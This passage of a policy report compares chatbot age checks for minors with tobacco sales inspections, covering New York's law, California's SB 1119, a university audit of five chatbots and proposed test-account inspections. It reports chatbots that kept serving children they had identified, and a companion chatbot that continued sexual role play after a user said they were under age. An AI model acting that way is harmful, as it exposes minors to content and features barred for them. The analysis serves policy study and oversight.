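| Claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority | One reply, in most cases |
| Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | One reply, in most cases |
| Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | Several judges and an agreed standard |
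| Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | Several judges and an agreed standard |
| Use health or personal information from over 12 hours ago or from an earlier session | Two sessions |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | One reply, in most cases |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general lists | Regulations that name them |
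| Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | A set of test conversations |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | A set of test conversations |
| Put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails | Probably the company's own records |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material | A set of test conversations |

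The first rule covers fictional human characters, so it would prohibit much of what Character.AI used to offer minors. Other rules could have awkward results if read literally. The sixth would stop a chatbot from taking into account that a teenager had mentioned suicidal thoughts in an earlier session, and the fifth might stop it from asking an upset teenager how they feel. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

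### What counts as an adequate check

A company may offer these features only if it has no "actual knowledge" that the user is under 18 and has also used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The attorney general can write rules on approved methods. Until rules are in effect, a temporary standard applies:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little data as is reasonable.
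- The company may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.
- Users must have a choice of methods, including one that needs no government identification or keeps them anonymous to the company.
- The company must delete the data immediately after the check and use it for nothing else, unless another law requires otherwise.

ChatGPT now puts a new user who claims to be 19 in the adult version, and may restrict the account later. Under the New York law, OpenAI would have to check that user's age first or withhold the twelve features in the meantime. Age inference can't classify a new user immediately, so it could at best unlock the features later, and only if the attorney general or a court accepts the method as reasonable. A company that withholds the features from everyone doesn't need to check ages.

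The chatbot law is more lenient about mistakes than tobacco law, under which a shop that sells cigarettes to a 15-year-old breaks the rules even if the clerk thought she was 25. If the same girl passes a chatbot company's reasonable face scan and never mentions her age, the company has probably not broken the law, because it used a proper check and doesn't know she is a minor. An inspector who finds a minor using the barred features would therefore still have to show that the check was inadequate or that the company knew her age.

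Besides penalties of $25,000 per violation, the attorney general can ask a court to stop the conduct, take the profits and order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text does not specify what counts as one violation. If each unchecked user counts as a violation, a hundred users expose a company to $2.5 million in penalties. The total would be far higher if each message counts as a violation.

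### Rules elsewhere

The federal GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, whereas New York lets a 16-year-old keep using a chatbot without the barred features. As introduced, the bill would also require companies to verify users' ages by something stronger than a typed birth date. Chen (2026), writing for Persona, the age-check firm that OpenAI uses, still listed the bill as a proposal in August. The Associated Press reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Another federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* (2025), would require parental accounts and block minors only from companions that engage in sexually explicit communication.

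California is moving part of the age check to the device. Under a 2025 law, developers must request an age signal from the operating system or app store when a user downloads and opens an app, according to CalMatters' summary of a related bill. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The signal depends on the age someone enters when setting up the device. A parent setting up a child's phone may well enter the true age, but a teenager setting up their own may not. New York doesn't accept a user's own claim to be an adult, so a signal based on such a claim shouldn't be enough there.

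Australian industry codes, which the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025, have applied to AI companions since March 2026. Companion services must use age assurance to keep minors away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm. The codes deal with harmful content, while New York also forbids a chatbot to act like a friend. Australia's new Digital Duty of Care Act (Section 7) will also cover chatbots.

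### Questions from a tobacco inspector

California has also passed a chatbot law, SB 1119, which was signed on 10 September. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential, according to a summary by the bill tracker GovBuddy (*SB 1119*).

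A year earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

The table compares these two state laws with the Synar programme for tobacco (Section 2).

| | Tobacco shops under Synar | New York's chatbot law | California's SB 1119 |
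|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The state | Nobody has a duty to | An independent auditor |
| How often? | Every year | Not set | Every year, in an earlier version |
| With what sample? | Random, to within three percentage points | Not set | Unclear |
| Who pays? | The state | The attorney general, for any tests | Unclear |
| Are the results public? | Yes, as a violation rate | No duty to publish | No, the audit reports are confidential |

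The annual schedule comes from *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier text of the bill. The analysis also describes required reports by the attorney general. Those reports could give the public some figures, but an audit of a company's paperwork would not show how often minors get through.

New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints. Complaints will mostly come from people who notice a problem, such as a parent who finds a disturbing conversation, while a 14-year-old who enjoys the adult version has no reason to complain. Lawsuits also tend to come after the harm. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and that the company had broken consumer protection laws.

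### An audit of five chatbots

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a compliance check on chatbots. The university team tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026 to see whether they could recognise a child and whether they would then act on it. The companies' policies barred children under 13, although Google made an exception for accounts that parents supervise.

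The team ran 1,050 automated trials, each in a new private browser window without logging in. A script typed messages that a user of 5, 7, 9 or 11 might send, with spelling to match. Some messages gave the child's age, birth date or school year. Others only hinted at it, for example by asking about a cartoon or a sum. Further trials imitated teenagers and adults, using hints alone. After each message, the script asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. At the end, it asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

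Most trials tested a single message. In the other 90, the script sent all the messages for one simulated user in a single chat, with the hints first. The table shows how often the chatbots put the user in the right age group (under 13, 13 to 17, or adult).

| Simulated user | Correct after a single message | Correct in one long chat |
|---|---|---|
| Child who states age, birth date or school year | 93% | 99% |
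| Child who only gives hints | 19% | 30% |
| Teenager who only gives hints | 78% | 87% |
| Adult who only gives hints | 79% | 99% |

No chatbot blocked any child it had identified. Children gave their age in 360 of the trials, so the violation rate under the companies' own policies was 100 per cent. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user who described a similar case outside a test, in which a companion chatbot kept using sexual language in a role play after the user said they were under age.

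Hints worked worst near the age limit. After six hints in one chat, the chatbots recognised 10 of 15 simulated 5-year-olds but only 1 of 15 simulated 11-year-olds. The younger children's misspellings probably helped. A company that relies on hints would therefore miss most of the older children, but that wouldn't excuse ignoring a child who states her age. Figueira and colleagues note that, under American guidance on children's privacy, such a statement can give a company actual knowledge of the child's age. If New York's courts take the same view, a company that ignores the statement would be breaking the new law.

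Figueira and colleagues accuse the chatbots of "willful ignorance", partly because some insisted that a user was not a child after being told otherwise. Their main example is weak evidence for this. ChatGPT correctly worked out that a user born in July 2020 was 5, then claimed that the same birth date made the user 16, which looks more like an arithmetic mistake than pretence. The evidence that the chatbots failed to act is much stronger than the evidence that they did so willfully.

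The audit has limits as a model for inspectors. The team stayed logged out because it would otherwise have needed 1,050 accounts, so it could not test systems that judge age from an account's history, such as OpenAI's. It also checked whether a chatbot blocked the user or suggested speaking to a parent, whereas New York inspectors would need to check whether the chatbot provides any of the twelve features to users aged 13 to 17. The scripts may also differ from how real children write.

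### A programme of test accounts

New York's law makes one kind of inspection unusually easy. It bars companies from offering the features to any user whose age they have not checked, so the test user can be an adult. A 40-year-old inspector could open an account from inside the state, claim to be 25, complete no age check and enter a fixed set of prompts. If the chatbot uses a barred feature, the company has broken the law, just as a shop breaks an FDA rule by not asking a 28-year-old for identification. This test takes minutes, whereas testing age inference could take weeks.

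In a second test, adults would again run the accounts, this time with a stated age of 13 to 17, to see whether the restricted version leaves out the twelve features. Only a third test, of the age check itself, would need real teenagers. With their parents' consent, they would attempt the check under supervision but not enter the adult version. Adults should take the same check, because a company could otherwise score well on the test by turning away everyone who looks young.

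More tests give more precise results. If a chatbot's true violation rate is *p* and inspectors run *n* independent tests, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For a rate of 10 per cent and 100 tests, that is about 6 percentage points, so most rounds of 100 tests would find between 4 and 16 violations.

| Tests of one chatbot | Margin of error if the true rate is 10% | Chance of finding no violations if the true rate is 1% |
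|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 61% |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 37% |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 13% |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | Under 0.1% |

With a hundred tests, inspectors could identify a chatbot that often fails, but they could not measure a modest improvement. To show reliably that a company had cut its failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent, they would need more than 400 tests of each chatbot before the change and as many after it. If they spread a hundred tests over ten chatbots, the margin of error for each would be about 19 percentage points.

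The formula assumes that each test is independent. A hundred test accounts that send identical messages from the same device amount to little more than one test, and a company could learn to recognise them. Inspectors would have to vary the ages, devices, subjects and times of day. The law should also let them open test accounts that a company's terms of service would forbid, without telling the company which accounts they are.

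Testing chatbots every quarter would be a reasonable start, since the effect of a check on an alcohol shop faded within three months. Software doesn't become careless as a clerk does, but a company can change its model overnight, so a major update should also trigger a test. Inspectors could test the ten most popular chatbots each quarter. They could also test a random sample of smaller ones, because visitors to pornography sites moved to small sites that Ofcom had not investigated.

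Testing ten chatbots four times a year, with 100 tests per chatbot each time, would take 4,000 tests. At about $360 each, the cost of an early FDA tobacco inspection, the programme would cost roughly $1.4 million a year. Automation could lower that, since the university team's trials took about five minutes each. The state could cover the cost by charging large chatbot companies an annual fee. If ten of the 100 tests in a round found violations, and each counted separately, the penalties could reach $250,000, while the tests would cost $36,000. Publishing each chatbot's violation, false pass and false flag rates would let parents compare products and let companies see how they rank.

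### Objections to compulsory checks

Privacy groups object that age checks make adults identify themselves to use a lawful service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has long opposed compulsory age checks because they create records that can leak and because they discourage people from speaking or reading anonymously. Lecher reports that in 2026 the EFF urged Newsom to veto a separate California bill on social media for under-16s, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The privacy objection could be stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things they would not post in public.

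New York's law partly addresses the privacy risk of age checks. Companies must delete the data and offer at least one method that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to them. Adults who refuse any check can still use a chatbot, but without features such as memory of personal matters from earlier sessions. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigned for the law, also called for age assurance that protects privacy. The deletion rule protects users only if it is enforced, so inspectors should test whether companies delete the data as well as whether they check ages.

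A free-speech challenge has become harder to win since the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography. But that ruling concerned material that minors have no right to see, so it may protect only the ban on sexually explicit material. Minors have a right to hear opinions, so a court could treat a ban on chatbots giving personal opinions differently.

Other critics accept the aim but reject the method. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying age verification and bans from social media laws, which cut children off from benefits instead of addressing the risks. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and more power for parents. New York's law partly fits this approach, because it restricts particular behaviour and lets minors keep using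 chatbots. Some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study asked for a similar approach because they feared losing emotional and creative support. Relying on parents has a weakness, though, because a third of the Australian parents whose children used social media didn't know they did.

The Business Council, a New York business group, called an earlier version overbroad in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It warned that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools and that compulsory age checks contradicted the "actual knowledge" standard. Legislators have since added the exemption for research and technical tools. Compulsory checks are compatible with the standard, which protects a company whose proper check fails, but the complaint that the twelve features are too broad remains fair. Assemblyman Alex Bores, a sponsor, argued that legislators had to act to prevent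 more deaths like that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

Age checks would burden small companies more, because setting them up can cost tens of thousands of pounds (Section 6). A set-up cost of £30,000 is £3 per user for a start-up with 10,000 users and less than a penny per user for a company with 10 million. A small homework helper can avoid the expense by leaving out the twelve features, but a small companion app can't, because those features are its product. Exempting small companies would help them compete, but it would also give minors an obvious alternative, as the unchecked pornography sites did in Britain. A shared age check that several companies could use would lower the cost without leaving some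 apps unchecked.

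## How a chatbot differs from a pack of cigarettes

The inspections proposed in Section 10 are modeled on tobacco inspections. They are based on the assumption that age gates on chatbots will stop some minors and let others through, much as age gates on goods do. That assumption relies on five facts about cigarettes, each of which is at most partly true of chatbots.

| Cigarettes | Chatbots | Effect on an AI age gate | Confidence |
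|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who shares them has fewer left | Lending an account costs the lender almost nothing | Likelier to fail | High on the direction, low on the size |
| Every substitute has a seller | There are hundreds of companion apps, and models that run without any company | Likelier to fail, especially if it shuts minors out | Moderate |
| The clerk sees the buyer briefly | The company sees every conversation | Likelier to succeed, if the company acts on what it sees | Low |
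| The shop sells the whole product or nothing | The company can withhold one feature | Likelier to succeed | Moderate |
| A refused buyer loses nothing useful | Minors use chatbots for schoolwork and advice | Likelier to fail if it shuts minors out | Moderate |

### How many minors use chatbots

Minors use chatbots far more than cigarettes, which 6 per cent of American high school pupils smoked in 2019. The table combines two surveys from early 2026. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), produced for the eSafety Commissioner, covers 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17.

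| Share of children | Under 13 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Australia: have used an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT | 64% | 86% | 89% |
| Australia: have used a companion app, such as Character.AI | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| US children who use AI: for schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| US children who use AI: for advice about their health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% |
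| US children who use AI: to discuss feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% |

The Australian families came from online survey panels, so they may use technology more than average. In Britain, 56 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, according to Ofcom figures reported by DIGIT.

*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a later American survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 36 per cent of 9-year-olds, 55 per cent of 11-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds had used one. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, and the Institute concludes that age gating doesn't appear to be working. That conclusion is fair for gates that mostly accept whatever age a user types, but the survey offers little evidence about how a stronger check would perform.

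### Lending an account

A friend can share a chatbot login with several people at once without losing anything, except perhaps part of a paid plan's usage allowance, whereas a friend who gives a teenager a cigarette has one fewer to smoke.

A borrowed login also lasts longer than a pack of cigarettes. A minor who asks someone for help once a month and succeeds one time in ten can expect to get about one pack over a year, which soon runs out. At the same success rate, the minor has a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of getting at least one login that year, and the login works until someone changes the password.

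Sharing an account reduces privacy, because the lender and the borrower can usually read each other's conversations. Of the Australian children who had used an AI tool, 12 per cent wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing, and few of them would choose a parent's account for that. Neither person loses privacy if an adult sets up a separate account for the minor.

No survey seems to have measured how often people lend chatbot accounts. The nearest figures come from social media use in Australia before the age limit of 16. Medianet (2025), a press release service, reports that 54 per cent of the 8- to 12-year-olds who had used social media did so through a parent's or carer's account. Another 36 per cent had their own account, and most of those had help setting it up, usually from a parent. Teenagers get much of their tobacco from friends of the same age (Section 3), but young children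 seem to get access to online services mainly through a parent.

Parents don't always lend an account to get around a rule. For *Exploring Families’ Use and Mediation of Generative AI* (2025), Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues interviewed 12 American families in which a child had shared a parent's ChatGPT account. Ten of the 14 children were aged 8 to 12. Some parents read the conversations or allowed ChatGPT only on a shared device, while two families had no particular rules. A shared account can therefore give a parent more oversight than a linked teenage account, whose conversations parents can't read. The researchers recruited only families that shared an account, so the study can't show how common sharing is.

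A child may also use an adult's account without anyone lending it. Common Sense Media found that 37 per cent of American 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI do so on a shared family device. If a parent stays logged in, the child gets the adult version. A parent might notice missing cigarettes but has no reason to notice a few extra chats. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI, 94 per cent have it on their own device, so this problem mainly affects the youngest children.

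### Companion apps and downloaded models

A minor refused by one chatbot can try many others. The number of active apps that market themselves as companions rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* puts the number in app stores at almost 500.

Many chatbots have had little or no age check. Australia's regulator, eSafety, questioned Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and found that all four had relied on app store ratings or self-declared ages. After receiving eSafety's notices in October 2025, Chub AI withdrew from Australia and Character.AI introduced age checks there. Chai ended free chat and now requires a subscription, which keeps out minors without a payment card and adults who won't pay. Nomi promised further checks. A regulator can evidently change the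 behaviour of companies it contacts, but these were four out of hundreds.

Chinese services appear to be stricter. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), which compares the policies of six romantic AI platforms, found that the Chinese ones say they verify users' real names. One of them, Maoxiang, keeps verified minors in a restricted mode until they turn 18. Replika and Nomi only state that their services are for adults and that they may delete under-age accounts. The paper compares what the companies claim, and nobody tested whether the checks work.

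Estimates of how many minors use companions depend mostly on how "companion" is defined. Herbert and colleagues found that 8 per cent of Australian children, or about 200,000 nationally, had used an app marketed as a companion. Four per cent had done so in the past four weeks, and 2 per cent had used a companion whose terms allow only adults. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, cites a British survey in which 79 per cent of teenagers said they had used a companion, and most of those teenagers named ChatGPT.

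Few minors therefore use the unchecked apps now, but more might if the large chatbots shut them out. Visitors to pornography sites moved to unchecked ones within months (Section 6). Parents would be slow to notice a similar move between chatbots. In the Australian survey, 85 per cent of parents whose child had used an assistant knew about it, compared with 43 per cent of those whose child had used a companion.

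Moving from general-purpose chatbots to companions would probably make minors less safe. JCOTS describes a 2025 test in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis on 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots replied appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time and companions did so 22 per cent of the time, so companions gave unsuitable replies about four times as often. The rate of unsuitable replies is only a rough guide to harm, but in Section 1's example, a gate left minors worse off than no gate if the substitute was more than three times as harmful as the original.

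Tech Policy Press warns that restrictions could also push children towards open models, which people can download and run on their own computers. These models need no account, and no company sees or can restrict the conversations. Removing a model from a website doesn't delete the copies people already have. Tobacco has no close equivalent, because even an illegal seller has to find new stock.

Nobody seems to have counted the minors who run these models. When Herbert and colleagues let children name tools that weren't on their list, only 1 per cent named another assistant and fewer than 1 per cent named another companion. This suggests that the number is small, although a child might not mention such a model or might give the name of a listed brand. Running a capable model at home takes a fairly powerful computer and some skill, but both obstacles are shrinking, so the current number is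 a poor guide to the next few years.

Regulators have more influence over companion apps than over downloaded models. Most phone users get their apps from Apple or Google, which could remove companion apps that don't check users' ages, much as Shopify removed vapes (Section 5). Companions that run as websites would remain available.

### What a company sees after the first check

A clerk judges a customer's age in a few seconds and can't take the cigarettes back, but a chatbot company can restrict an account months after it opened, using everything the user has written since. Underage test buyers were more likely to get a sale in shops they had visited before (Section 1). A chatbot company, in principle, should get better at judging a user's age as it learns more about them.

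The table uses invented figures to show how quickly weak evidence could add up. It assumes that one in five of a minor's conversations contains a clue to their age, such as a mention of a school year, and that one in 50 of an adult's contains something that looks like such a clue. It also assumes that the company restricts an account after three clues.

| Conversations so far | Minors restricted | Adults restricted by mistake |
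|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 79% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 8% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 32% |

After 20 conversations, this simple rule works better than any single check based on such weak clues could. But mistakes about adults also add up, and by 100 conversations the company has restricted a third of adults. It would have to judge users by how often clues appear rather than by the total number, or offer a quick appeal. Most minors would also still have the adult version after their first ten conversations. Real clues are less regular than the ones in this example.

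Companies have not yet shown that they use this advantage. ChatGPT never restricted the testers who wrote as 13-year-olds for a week (Section 9), and chatbots that correctly identified a child kept answering (Section 10). Observation also fails when a user is logged out.

The same records could help after a gate has failed. A tobacconist doesn't see what happens to a customer's lungs, but a chatbot company has a copy of the harmful conversation. Parents often don't hear about these conversations. Of the American children who had used chatbots, 17 per cent had seen something they felt was wrong or unsuitable for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. A regulator with access to the records could learn more than one that waited for complaints, but that access would seriously intrude on users' privacy.

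### Withholding one feature

A chatbot company can change what its product does for one customer. The closest equivalent in tobacco is a ban on flavours, such as California's, which applies to adults too. JCOTS reports that Google stops its chatbot from simulating intimacy or acting as a companion when the user is a minor. Meta has announced settings that let parents block some or all of its AI characters, and Snapchat lets parents switch off its chatbot.

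A chatbot can offer minors a restricted version, which should weaken their motive to get past the gate. Among Australian children who had used AI tools, 68 per cent wanted help with schoolwork, organisation or solving problems, and 55 per cent were curious or wanted fun or relaxation. A restricted version can still offer most of this. But 29 per cent wanted personal support or connection, which the restrictions affect most. A restricted version may therefore satisfy the minors who were at little risk and lose some of those it was meant to protect. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that minors may leave for less regulated products if they think theirs is inferior.

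A chatbot's features are also harder to separate than products on a shelf. Someone can label the videos on a pornography site, but a chatbot writes each answer when the user asks, so no one can inspect the answers in advance. Restricting companion apps alone would not solve the problem, because half of the Australian children who had used assistants had used them for personal or social reasons. Rules on particular behaviour, like New York's, fit this pattern of use better than a ban on a type of app.

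Minors will probably evade a partial gate less than a complete one. Whether a partial gate reduces harm is much less certain, because nobody has tested it (Section 9).

### What a refusal costs

A shop that wrongly refuses to sell an adult cigarettes causes an inconvenience, and one that rightly refuses a minor takes away nothing of value. A chatbot company can deprive a minor of something useful even when it is right to refuse them. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. They found that 54 per cent had used chatbots for schoolwork and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. About a quarter of all the teenagers found chatbots extremely or very helpful for completing schoolwork, another quarter found them somewhat helpful, and 3 per cent found them of little or no help.

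Children ask chatbots for some advice that would be hard to ask for elsewhere. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a survey by Thorn, a child safety charity, in which 26 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds had sought information or advice about puberty or sexual health from AI.

Chatbots' benefit to learning is disputed. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork do so in ways that offload critical thinking. Pupils who say a chatbot helped them complete an assignment may have learned less from the assignment. If so, keeping some of them away from chatbots would harm their learning less than their answers suggest.

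Even a disputed benefit makes a strict gate harder to maintain, because adults who would never buy a child cigarettes may help the same child use a homework tool. In Australia, 87 per cent of parents have used an AI assistant themselves. Schools also provide access, and 44 per cent of young Americans who use AI do so on a school device.

Mistakes can also last longer than in a shop, where a refused adult can try another shop. *Age Matters* (2026), a study of app reviews, found complaints that an age check had miscalculated a user's age or permanently locked their account after one wrong entry. Reviews can't show how often this happens. Appeals that require an identity document don't help the 2.6 million Americans who, according to Transformer, have no government identification. Other users refuse to prove their age, including one in Namvarpour and colleagues' study who left a platform that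 asked for a face check.

The more a user loses by being restricted, the surer a company should be that the user is a minor before it acts. A restriction does more good than harm if *p* is greater than *B* ÷ *H*, where *p* is the chance that the user is a minor, *B* is the benefit that anyone loses by being restricted, and *H* is the harm that the restriction would spare a minor. For cigarettes, *B* is close to zero, so it makes sense for a clerk to ask anyone who looks under 30 for identification.

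Suppose that shutting someone out of a chatbot does a quarter as much harm as it would prevent if they were a minor. The company should then shut a user out only if it is at least 25 per cent sure that they are a minor. If moving someone to a restricted version does a twentieth as much harm as it would prevent, 5 per cent is enough. Roughly one ChatGPT user in ten is a teenager, so by this reasoning the company should put every new user in the restricted version until it has evidence that they are an adult, but should not shut every new user out. Nobody has measured these harms for chatbots, but a company can reduce the harm of restriction by making the restricted version more useful and appeals easier.
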